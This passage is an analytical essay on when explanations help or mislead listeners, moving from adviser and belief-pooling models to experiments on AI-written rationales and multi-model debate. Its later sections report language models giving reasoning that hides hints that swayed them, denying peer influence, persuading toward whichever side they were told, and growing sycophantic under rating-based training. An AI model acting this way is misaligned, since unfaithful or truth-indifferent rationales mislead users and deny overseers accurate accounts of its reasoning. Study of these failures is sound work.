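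Now the adviser explains his choice. His explanation convinces her with probability r when he is right and w when he is wrong, whatever her test drives showed. If it convinces her, she buys the car he recommends, and otherwise she relies on her test drives. Her accuracy is

0.7 × [r + (1 − r) × 0.8] + 0.3 × (1 − w) × 0.8 = 0.8 + 0.14r − 0.24w

His explanation helps her only if he is right and her test drives misled her, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. It hurts her only if he is wrong and her test drives were right, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. She therefore gains only if r/w is above 0.24/0.14 = 12/7, which means his explanations must be more than about 1.7 times as convincing when he is right as when he is wrong.

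| Convinces her when he is right | Convinces her when he is wrong | Accuracy if she follows whatever convinces her | Accuracy if she knows both rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| 60% | 40% | 78.8% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| 20% | 80% | 63.6% | 86.4% |

In the last row, the adviser is most persuasive when he is wrong, perhaps because he works harder on weak cases. A buyer who knows this trusts her test drives when he convinces her and takes his advice when he doesn't. The two buyers hear the same explanations, but their accuracy differs by almost 23 points because they have different models of him.

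If the adviser is right with probability a and the listener with probability b, the rationale helps a listener who follows whatever convinces her only if

r/w > [b / (1 − b)] / [a / (1 − a)]

The right-hand side is her odds of being right divided by his. If they are equally likely to be right, any r above w is enough. If her test drives were right 90% of the time, his explanations would have to convince her nearly four times as often when he is right as when he is wrong. An adviser who chooses his story after seeing the record can usually find one that fits whichever car he picked, which brings r and w closer together.

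Explanations can also do harm by failing to convince. Suppose her test drives are right only 60% of the time. If she sees only the adviser's choice, she should copy it, and she will be right 70% of the time. Now suppose she also hears his explanation, which convinces her 30% of the time when he is right and 20% when he is wrong. If she follows her test drives whenever she is unconvinced, her accuracy is only 64.8%, because she turns down many good recommendations that he explained badly.

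### What later buyers lose

A buyer convinced by the adviser buys the car he chose, whatever her own test drives showed, so other people learn nothing from her choice that they hadn't already learned from his.

Suppose 21 buyers, each with test drives that are right 80% of the time, consult the adviser and decide separately. A later buyer who hasn't driven either car copies the majority. If the 21 buyers see only the adviser's choice, they all rely on their own test drives, and the majority is wrong about one time in a thousand.

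Now suppose all 21 buyers hear an explanation of the kind in the table's first row, and that it convinces either everyone or no one. Each buyer's accuracy rises from 80% to 83.6%. But 6% of the time (0.3 × 0.2) the adviser is wrong and convinces them all, so the latecomer is wrong about 60 times as often as before. If the explanation always convinced everyone, she would be wrong 30% of the time. In the 60%/20% case, each buyer has the right model of the adviser and does what is best for herself but, like the diners in a cascade, doesn't consider the harm to the next person. A naive latecomer who treated 21 convinced buyers as 21 separate pieces of evidence would also be nearly certain that they were right.

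### Adopting someone else's reading of the evidence

The buyer could rely on her test drives when the adviser didn't convince her. She loses that protection if his explanation changes how she interprets them, for instance by persuading her that a rough ride is a sign of a sturdy car.

Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Contagious Misinterpretations*, study groups that exchange readings of this kind. Each person has a belief about which of several hypotheses is true. She also has an interpretation of each hypothesis, meaning the probability she gives to each possible observation if that hypothesis holds. In every period she does three things:

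1. She replaces her interpretation with a weighted geometric mean of her neighbors' interpretations, usually including her own, and rescales it so that the probabilities add up to 1.
2. She combines her neighbors' beliefs in the same way, though she may give people different weights for beliefs than for interpretations.
3. She makes a new observation of her own and applies Bayes' rule, using the interpretation from the first step.

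If only two observations are possible, taking the geometric mean means averaging the log odds. The benchmark is a group whose members tell each other their beliefs but keep their original interpretations. This is like seeing what others conclude without hearing their reasons, although a belief reveals more than a choice does.

In the paper's running example, two communities, each 70% vaccinated, want to know whether the vaccine works. If it did nothing, vaccinated people would make up 70% of severe cases, so it works if their share is below 70%. The communities agree on this but expect different shares.

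| Community | Expected vaccinated share of severe cases if the vaccine works | Expected share if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 30% | 70% |
| Demanding | 5% | 80% |

Suppose vaccinated people truly make up 40% of severe cases in both places, so the vaccine prevents about 71% of severe disease. Ten typical cases then include four vaccinated and six unvaccinated people. For the moderate community, each unvaccinated case multiplies the odds that the vaccine works by 7/3 and each vaccinated case divides them by 7/3, so ten cases favor the vaccine by about 5.4 to 1. For the demanding community, each unvaccinated case multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.2, or 4.75, but each vaccinated case divides them by 0.8/0.05, or 16. Ten cases therefore count against the vaccine by about 5.7 to 1, and this community rejects an effective vaccine because it expected one that prevents nearly all severe disease.

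If the communities share only beliefs, the more influential one largely decides the outcome. Give the moderate community 90% of the influence over beliefs, and everyone concludes that the vaccine works. Now let them share interpretations too, and give the demanding community 90% of the influence over those, perhaps because its view spreads more widely on social media. The odds that a severe case is unvaccinated, if the vaccine works, become

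(0.7/0.3)^0.1 × (0.95/0.05)^0.9 ≈ 15.4

So everyone comes to expect that vaccinated people will make up about 6% of severe cases if the vaccine works and, by the same calculation, about 79% if it doesn't. Given these expectations, ten typical cases count against the vaccine by about 3.4 to 1, and both communities become certain that it doesn't work. The moderate community still trusts its own judgment, but it now interprets its own hospital figures using someone else's expectations.

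If the influences are swapped, so that the demanding community dominates beliefs and the moderate one dominates interpretations, the group gets the answer wrong when it shares only beliefs but right when it also shares interpretations. Since the two communities see the same data, influence over beliefs stops mattering once they share interpretations. The demanding standard prevails if its community has more than about 64% of the influence over interpretations.

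Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides prove a general version of this. If everyone is connected, directly or through others, all interpretations converge to one geometric mean, weighted by each person's long-run influence over interpretations. Beliefs then concentrate on the hypothesis whose predictions, under that shared interpretation, have the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the group's pooled data. The pooled data are an average of what different people observe, weighted by their influence over beliefs. This is Berk's result applied to a group instead of an individual.

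Whether sharing interpretations helps depends on how well people initially read their own data. If everyone starts with an exactly accurate reading, and the group's evidence is enough to tell the hypotheses apart, sharing beliefs alone leads to the truth, so sharing interpretations can't improve the result. But it can still do harm, unless everyone sees the same kind of data, in which case it is safe barring an unlikely coincidence.

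For example, suppose the vaccine prevents 57% of severe disease in one community, where vaccinated people make up half of severe cases, and 98% in another, where they make up 5%. Each community expects exactly what it sees, but no single standard fits both sets of figures. If the first community dominates beliefs and the second dominates interpretations, everyone ends up rejecting a vaccine that works in both places, because people who have learned to expect 98% protection see 57% as failure.

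Neither unanimity nor confidence shows that the shared reading is right. In another version, vaccinated people make up 70% of severe cases in the moderate community and 30% in the demanding one, so the vaccine works only in the second. With the influences used in the paper, the group accepts the vaccine if it shares only beliefs and rejects it if it shares both. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides find that the group becomes certain about ten times faster when it shares both.

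The theory's main weakness is that the people in it never check their interpretations against what they see. In the vaccine example, vaccinated people make up 40% of severe cases, but the group expects either 6% or 79%. Anyone who compared these forecasts with the record would see that both were wrong. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides acknowledge this, and say that people might correct some misreadings if their interpretations also responded to data.

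### Swapping stories and keeping the best fit

People might instead follow Schwartzstein and Sunderam's rule and choose among the interpretations they hear by comparing them with the record. This would protect them in the vaccine case. For someone who starts out undecided, ten typical cases are about 37 times as likely under the moderate community's interpretations as under the demanding community's. Everyone who heard both would adopt the moderate ones, however loudly the demanding community spoke.

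This rule has a drawback when people swap stories freely. They give up a story only for one that fits the data at least as well, so the stories in circulation never fit worse over time, and the better a story fits, the less the data can change the beliefs of anyone who adopts it. For example, an investor who knows the true story of the five startups forecasts 57%. Then a friend tells her that the startups' record was bound to happen. His story fits better, so she adopts it and returns to her prior of 50%.

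Hearing his reasons made her worse off than seeing only his conclusion would have. If he had told her only his 50% forecast, she would have had no reason to change her own, because she knew he had seen the same record. He wasn't trying to deceive her. A group of sincere people who exchange explanations this way could persuade each other to abandon whatever they had learned from the record.

Of the two rules, pooling looks more like what Charles and Kendall's subjects did. They averaged the stories they heard, even when the data contradicted those stories. But the subjects got the stories from strangers and weren't allowed to talk.

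### What recorded explanations did

The used-car example doesn't show how large r and w are in practice. *Explanations* (Graeber, Roth and Schesch, 2024) reports an experiment from which we can estimate them. The experiment used 15 financial questions, each with a correct or widely accepted answer. One asks whether the money in a savings account will buy more or less after a year with 2.5% interest and 3% inflation, and another asks whether actively managed funds earn more after fees than passive ones.

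466 Americans answered the questions and recorded a spoken explanation for each answer, which produced 6,910 usable recordings with a median length of 26 seconds. Then 1,103 other people answered the same questions. For each question, they saw one speaker's answer, with or without hearing the explanation, and then answered again. The table gives the results from the 2024 version of the paper.

| | Saw the answer only | Also heard the explanation |
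|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 55.4% | 55.2% |
| Correct after | 59.5% | 62.7% |
| Wrong listeners who switched to a speaker's right answer | 42.8% | 55.8% |
| Right listeners who switched to a speaker's wrong answer | 23.1% | 22.9% |

Explanations helped right answers spread but, on average, did not reduce the spread of wrong ones. In the terms of the used-car example, r is about 0.56 and w about 0.23, a ratio of 2.4. The ratio needed here was only about 1, because speakers and listeners were right about equally often. Compared with answers alone, explanations raised r and left w unchanged, so at these rates no mix of speakers and listeners would have done better by seeing only the answers.

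The benefit varied by question. The effect of explanations on r minus their effect on w was largest, at 26 points, for a question about compound interest. It was slightly negative for a question about how a share's volatility affects the value of a call option (the right to buy the share later at a fixed price). This may be because a listener can check a claim about compound interest by doing the multiplication, whereas the option question requires some theory, but two questions are weak evidence.

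Explanations did more than reveal how sure the speaker was. In a separate experiment, people who saw the speaker's answer and his stated confidence, from 0 to 100, did about as well as those who saw only the answer. The effect also did not depend mainly on his voice. After reading a transcript, 50.9% of people with wrong answers switched to a right one. The effect of the transcript was about three fifths as large as that of the recording.

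### Why so many people didn't switch

Even after hearing an explanation, 44% of listeners who had the wrong answer failed to adopt the speaker's right one. One possible reason is that people discount evidence they didn't find themselves. In *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026), participants in Chennai guessed how many of the balls in an urn were red, using two sets of random draws. When they learned about a partner's set in conversation, they responded to it 54% less than to their own draws. Telling them directly what the partner had drawn didn't help. In a second experiment, they watched the partner draw the balls and still responded 41% less.

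The gap was smaller, at 17%, among 4,489 people who took part online in Britain and the United States. Most didn't know they were giving less weight to their partner's draws. The 77% who said they had treated both sets of draws the same still responded 15% less to the partner's, on average.

Conlon and colleagues studied draws from an urn rather than reasons, but the same habit would protect a well-informed listener from bad advice, though it would also lead them to ignore some good advice. It might not protect a listener who adopts someone else's interpretation. The moderate community goes wrong by misreading its own hospital figures, and people take their own evidence most seriously.

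### Sound arguments and rich ones

The explanations for wrong answers were often poor, so it is odd that hearing them didn't deter listeners. *Annotation Scheme and Survey Instructions for "Explanations"* (Graeber, Roth and Schesch, 2025) classifies an argument as sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. One example is that active funds charge higher fees, which reduce what investors earn. An argument is fallacious if it bears on the question but has a false premise or doesn't support its conclusion. The claim that active managers can predict the market is an example. One speaker gave an irrelevant argument, that "actively" sounds better than "passively".

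| Best argument in the explanation | Speaker right, listener wrong | Speaker wrong, listener right |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 55.8% | 4.7% |
| Fallacious | 10.5% | 51.0% |
| Irrelevant | 17.7% | 22.6% |
| None | 16.0% | 21.8% |

If listeners had switched only when they heard a sound argument for a different answer, their accuracy would have risen by about 11 points instead of 7.5. But telling whether an argument's premises are true takes some knowledge of finance, and people with that knowledge would have needed the explanation less.

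Some explanations also did harm that doesn't show in the average. The most common argument about funds was that active ones can react quickly to the market. It appeared in 57% of the explanations for the wrong answer and 3% of those for the right one. Listeners who had the right answer and heard this argument were more than 20 percentage points more likely to switch to the wrong one than if they had seen only the speaker's answer. Since the overall effect was zero, other explanations for wrong answers must have made listeners less likely to adopt those answers.

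Argument quality accounts for at most a quarter of the difference in effect between explanations for right and wrong answers. Graeber and colleagues attribute about 60% of the difference to richness, which they measured by having GPT-4 score how detailed, well organized and nuanced each explanation was. Explanations for right answers scored 0.76 standard deviations higher on average, and listeners were 11.8 percentage points more likely to adopt an answer for each additional standard deviation. Richness was a useful guide in this experiment because people who knew the answer had more to say about it.

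Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2026) describe the average benefit more cautiously in the abstract of a later version of *Explanations*. They write that listening to explanations "somewhat" improves accuracy, with large differences between cases, whereas in 2024 they wrote that it "strongly" improves accuracy. They still report the contrast between right and wrong answers and the 60% figure.

### When the speaker wants agreement

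Speakers could earn $10 if a listener answered correctly after hearing them, so they had a reason to be honest and gained nothing by persuading listeners of a wrong answer. Listeners knew this. The questions also had little to do with anyone's politics or self-image. Graeber and colleagues warn that the link between richness and truth could weaken or reverse when speakers want to persuade, and note that political conspiracy theories can be very rich. Barron and Fries's investors ended up further from the truth when their advisers had a conflict of interest.

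The 2024 figures allow a rough estimate of how much the link matters. Suppose an adviser, human or AI, explains wrong answers as richly as right ones. If richness itself persuades people, which the correlation doesn't prove, the share of listeners who start out right but switch to a wrong answer would rise by about 9 percentage points (0.76 × 11.8), to 32%. Hearing explanations would still be slightly better than seeing answers alone for the people in this experiment, because the gain among listeners who start out wrong is 13 points. But a listener whose odds of being right were more than about 1.5 times the adviser's would now do better seeing only the answer.

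## Do AI-written rationales act like false narratives?

Chatbots run on language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next, and they usually give reasons with their answers. Those reasons might mislead a reader the way a broker's story misleads an investor. For that to happen, the stated reasons would have to differ from whatever produced the answer, and they would have to be convincing even when the answer is wrong. Readers would also have to misjudge how much the reasons reveal.

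### Do the reasons report what produced the answer?

A rationale is faithful if it reports the considerations that produced the answer. Researchers can't easily observe these considerations, so they introduce one themselves. They ask a model the same question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful rationale should give the hint as a reason.

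As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a cue, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, could sway a model even though its step-by-step explanation never mentioned the cue. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, measured how often this happens. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39%.

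Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models that write out their reasoning before they answer. He gave them 498 multiple-choice exam questions with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. A language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Planted hint | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
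| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contain an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models weren't noticeably more faithful. The rates depend a good deal on wording and method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its rate in 2025, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. A second method, which counted any mention of certain key phrases, gave 97.3% for the professor hint instead of 53.9%. So the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often didn't seem to admit relying on him.

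Most readers see only the final answer and the short explanation that comes with it. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of misled answers mentioned the hint in the reasoning text, but only 28.6% did in the final text. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Someone who read only the final text and threw out every answer that mentioned a hint would therefore miss most of the misled answers.

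This is good evidence that a rationale can leave out what produced the answer. It doesn't show how often that happens on ordinary questions, because Young counted only answers that a misleading hint had changed. He also didn't test closed commercial models, which many people use.

A model's rationale may leave out the influence of another model's answer. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) asked models that had gone along with a group what they thought of the others' answers. Qwen2-72B tended to deny that the group had influenced it. In the rare cases where it then changed to the right answer, it credited its own reflection. A reader who believed such a denial would count a copied answer as independent evidence, which is the mistake studied by Bohren and by Eyster and Rabin.

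### Faithful reasons and useful ones

A rationale that misreports how a model reached its answer doesn't always harm the reader. A model might pick the right answer because of a hint and then write a valid proof of it. A reader who checks the proof will be right about the answer, even though the proof doesn't report how the model got it. A faithful rationale can also mislead the reader, if it reports a bad argument that led the model to a wrong answer.

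Explanations help the reader only if they meet the break-even condition from the used-car example, which requires them to be convincing sufficiently more often for right answers than for wrong ones. A faithful explanation helps meet that condition when it reveals a bad reason for an answer. "I chose B because a professor said so" is less convincing than an invented argument for B, and in Young's experiment B was always wrong.

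*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly distinguishes a plausible reason for a decision from its actual source. The distinction matters most to someone trying to predict what the model will do next. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions. The model's explanations helped when they stated a rule it actually applied. Persuasive explanations that revealed nothing about its later answers could distract people.

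### Are the reasons convincing when the answer is wrong?

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI explanations affect people's decisions. Each of 320 participants judged 20 cases, deciding either whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to give its prediction first and then explain it, much as a broker explains a record that already exists.

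The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy, although Marusich and colleagues had expected more persuasive ones to lower it. But people followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. This increase was smaller with persuasive explanations and tapered off with extremely persuasive ones. In an unplanned analysis, people given explanations also followed wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the one for right predictions.

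The unchanged accuracy is less reassuring than it looks. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who followed a right prediction was right and anyone who followed a wrong one was wrong. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time. If explanations make people follow right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, accuracy changes by

0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points

Readers would gain 2 points even though the explanations did not help them tell good predictions from bad ones. With 80 people in each condition, chance typically produces a difference of about 1.6 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a 2-point effect. Explanations would lower accuracy only if people started following wrong predictions at more than 7/3 times the rate at which they started following right ones. The experiment therefore supports the idea that AI explanations can be as convincing for wrong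 answers as for right ones, but it provides no evidence that people would be better off without them.

Participants also learned the correct answer after every case, so they could find out how far to trust the predictions. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice don't get this feedback.

In this experiment, each explanation supported GPT-4o's actual prediction. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues in which explanations written to deceive were more persuasive than accurate ones. If that holds more widely, a model set up to deceive would resemble the adviser who is most convincing when he is wrong.

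People can also set a model to argue for either side. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had GPT-5 discuss statements such as "Social media are making people stupid". They instructed it to argue against the statement if the person had started out agreeing, and for it otherwise. People moved towards GPT-5's side more than a control group that had talked to it about something else. Of the people whose beliefs the researchers tracked, about half barely moved, while the rest shifted a lot early in the conversation and then drifted partway back.

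Moore and colleagues conclude from earlier research that language models now seem to persuade people better than other people do. Their own experiment shows that one model can persuade people toward whichever side it is told to take, but it can't compare right answers with wrong ones because the statements were matters of opinion. In ordinary use, nobody tells the model which side to take, and right answers may be easier to defend.

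### When the reader is another language model

Language models increasingly read one another's answers, often in a "debate" where several models answer a question, then answer it again after reading the others' responses. Researchers can show the same model both another model's choice and the reasons for it, which makes it easy to compare their effects.

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 exam questions separately. The copies disagreed on about 1,040 of them. On those questions, each copy answered again under three conditions: after simply reconsidering, after seeing the other four answers, and after seeing those answers with the reasoning behind them.

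| Condition | Individual accuracy on disputed questions | Majority vote on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| Reconsiders alone | 42.2% | 77.4% |
| Sees the others' answers | 44.5% | 77.2% |
| Sees their answers and reasons | 45.9% | 77.4% |

On average, copies that saw the reasons did no worse than copies that saw only the choices. Individual copies scored 1.4 points higher with reasons, but the majority vote gained only about eight questions in 4,900, which brought it level with the copies that had reconsidered alone. Exchanging reasons also took 57% more text than reconsidering alone.

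Reasons mostly made copies of GPT-4o more willing to switch answers, whether the new answer was right or wrong, a worrying pattern that is not visible in the average. Hao and colleagues calculated how often copies switched to another's answer, after adjusting for how many others supported their first answer. When copies saw answers alone, 33.1% of those that were wrong and could see a right answer switched to it, while about 24.4% of those that were right switched to a wrong answer. Adding reasons raised both figures by 7 to 8 percentage points, to 40.4% and 32.1%. In the experiment by Graeber and colleagues, by contrast, people's spoken explanations raised only the rate of switching from wrong answers to right ones. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used quite different questions and groups.

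In 487 cases, a copy kept its answer when it reconsidered and when it saw the others' answers, but changed it when it saw their reasons. It went from wrong to right in 146 cases, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in 175.

To test the effect of a bad argument, Hao and colleagues selected 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed likely to be misled. They showed the model a wrong answer from one peer and varied only how the peer presented it. They then gave the same material to two other models.

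| How the peer presents its wrong answer | GPT-4o adopts it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopts it | Qwen3-Plus adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Adds a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Adds general text that doesn't solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Adds a plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The plausible argument persuaded all three models more often than the bare answer did, by 17 to 31 percentage points. Empty text persuaded GPT-4o but made DeepSeek's model more resistant. These percentages don't measure how easily the models are misled in general, because the researchers chose the cases based on GPT-4o's weaknesses. They also didn't test a peer arguing for the right answer, and good arguments for right answers might have worked even better.

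### Does debate help or harm?

Models influence one another mostly through their reasoning. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) removed either the answers or the reasoning from messages that disagreed with the model reading them. Answers alone moved that model towards its peers by 0.59 on a log-odds scale, and reasoning alone by 1.31, which multiplies the odds of adopting a peer's answer by about 1.8 and 3.7 respectively.

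The influence improves accuracy in some experiments and reduces it in others. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn and Satija, 2025) reports that models often abandoned right answers after reading their peers' reasoning, and that accuracy could fall as a debate went on, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, the subject closest to the theory's narratives, and corrected wrong answers far more often than they abandoned right ones. But one of the two, Qwen3, tended to sound more convincing to non-experts even when it was wrong.

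*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) likewise finds that sound reasoning drives accurate corrections. Oddly, in groups of eight, teammates of a strong model that gave good reasons corrected themselves 80% of the time, while teammates of a weaker one did so 93% of the time. Good reasons apparently aren't enough if the reader can't use them, though the groups may have differed in other ways.

Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, tested whether rationales have to match the answers they come with. Six copies of a small model exchanged answers and short rationales over 20 rounds. On 100 exam questions, final accuracy was 43.0% when each rationale belonged to its answer and 42.4% when the researchers shuffled the rationales among the answers. This suggests that the copies did not learn much from the arguments.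 Accuracy was 36.6% when the copies chose their answers first and wrote rationales afterwards, but this may be because they had to answer without thinking first. On an easier set of questions, all three versions scored about 88%. The test used only one random starting point, so small differences could be due to chance.

As a remedy, Hao and colleagues told the copies most likely to switch to judge for themselves. This reduced harmful switches by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) varied whether a wrong message was presented as a teammate's or a tool's, and whether the reader was told to put evidence first. Neither change made a detectable difference. In 49 of the 51 switches from right to wrong that the paper examined, the reader adopted the peer's wrong answer.

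Having the reader reason for itself looks more promising. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models conformed to a unanimous wrong majority 13.3% of the time when they answered directly and 6.7% of the time when they first reasoned step by step. The paper gives a rate of 32% for people.

### Are several models several pieces of evidence?

A reader who sees five copies of one model agree may mistake them for five independent opinions. In figures from Hao and colleagues, a single copy was right 75.1% of the time, and a majority of five was right 76.2% of the time. If the copies had made independent mistakes, the majority would have been right about 90% of the time.

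Their figures also imply that all five copies of GPT-4o were wrong together on about 550 of the 4,900 questions. If their mistakes had been independent, this would have happened on about five. Asking GPT-4o five times therefore gives almost no more information than asking it once.

Copies of one model are the extreme case. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) cites theoretical work by Estornell and Liu, according to which models that share an architecture or training data make correlated errors, so a wrong majority can dominate a debate. Models from different companies plausibly make correlated errors too, because they learn from much of the same text, but we can't determine from theory how strong the correlation is.

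Models respond strongly to how many others agree. When Hao and colleagues controlled which answers the four peers gave, a copy's accuracy was 5.6% if none of the peers was right, 14.0% if one was, 61.2% if two were and 89.2% if three were. Following a large majority is reasonable if its members judged independently. If they are copies, counting each answer as separate evidence is a mistake, like assuming that everyone in a restaurant queue chose the restaurant independently.

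Agreement among peers can also lead models with different wrong answers to converge on the same one. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), when every peer gave the same wrong answer, 56.8% of models that had started with a different wrong answer switched to it. Someone who saw only the final answers would find more agreement and might mistake it for confirmation.

It is less clear whether models herd as readily as the theory's naive diners. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), models choose items one after another and see how many earlier models recommended each, much like diners in the restaurant queue. But the models tested in *Steering the Herd* (2025) overreacted to private evidence that contradicted their beliefs, so they needed stronger public evidence before they ignored their private evidence. That is closer to the behavior of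 the human subjects in Weizsäcker's data, who follow others too little.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) goes further, arguing that better models make cascades worse because their reasons sound authoritative and are harder for other models to dispute. It reports that large models agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected almost no errors, while small ones agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. But large models that reason in similar ways would agree that often even if none had read the others' reasons. Only a comparison with models answering separately could show that the reasons caused the agreement.

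### How far does the analogy go?

The closest match is Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory of persuasion by good fit. A language model that answers first and explains afterwards is like the broker, since it can look for whatever argument best suits a conclusion it has already reached. Hao and colleagues got plausible arguments for wrong answers from a language model simply by asking for them.

Models can also be the audience for such stories. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,090 rumors from six events on Twitter. The models received only truthful information, which fit a coherent account but did not prove it. Twelve of the 14 accepted more than 65% of the rumors, often with too much confidence. This looks like choosing a story by how well it fits the evidence, but researchers would have to vary the fit to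 confirm that, as Barron and Fries did with their investors.

Training could make AI-written rationales more like false narratives. Companies train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may rate an agreeable answer highly whether or not it is true. Young cites Sharma and colleagues, who found that five leading assistants consistently shifted their answers towards those users had suggested.

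In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a small model by rewarding it when another model moved towards the position it was arguing for, whether or not that position was true. The small model became about as persuasive as much larger ones, and its skill carried over to other readers. The result shows that a model can learn to persuade without being rewarded for being right, but the readers in training were all language models, so it isn't evidence about the effects of human ratings. The experiment borrows from a theory in which the reader knows the persuader's rule for choosing what to reveal and so can't end up worse off on average. People who read a chatbot's reasons rarely have that knowledge.

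The theory of shared interpretations by Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides gives another reason to care about rationales. A chatbot that millions of people consult could influence how they all interpret their own experience, even if few of them accept its answers. As in the vaccine example, this influence could help or harm them. A chatbot that interprets medical results better than most patients do could do a lot of good.

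The analogy is also weaker because readers can check many rationales step by step. If a model multiplies two numbers or writes a short proof, it doesn't matter much how the model reached the answer or whether the answer was tailored to please the reader. A story about why a company failed is much harder to check. The danger of being misled should therefore be greatest in subjects where readers can't test the steps, which are also the ones where people most want an explanation.

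A model's written reasoning may also affect its answer. Many current models write out their reasoning before they settle on an answer, whereas a broker knows his conclusion from the start. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted the reasoning of Claude models to see whether the answer changed. It changed much more often on some tasks than on others. For tasks where the answer depends on the written reasoning, that reasoning is not a story made up afterwards.

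Spiegler's theory fits least well, because an AI's argument for an exam answer usually isn't a causal story and the reader, unlike the dieter, has no records to fit it to. The theory would apply more directly if a chatbot told people that a supplement works by removing a symptom and they looked up the two correlations themselves.

These experiments also don't support the idea that models prefer hopeful stories. They measure whether a model or a person accepts an answer, and almost none of the answers would make anyone's future look better. An assistant that tells people what they want to hear might produce the same beliefs as Eliaz and Spiegler's hopeful public, but the cause would differ because the hope would come from the users and the training.

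None of the experiments tests the whole hypothesis. Young knew what had influenced his models but didn't study how readers responded. Marusich and colleagues studied readers but didn't know what had produced GPT-4o's predictions, and Hao and colleagues didn't check whether the reasons their copies exchanged were faithful. A direct test would plant right and wrong hints, as Young did, and show people the answer alone, with its short explanation, or with the full reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, people who read only the short explanation should follow more of the wrong answers that the hints suggested than people who see only the answer, and those who read the full reasoning should follow fewer.
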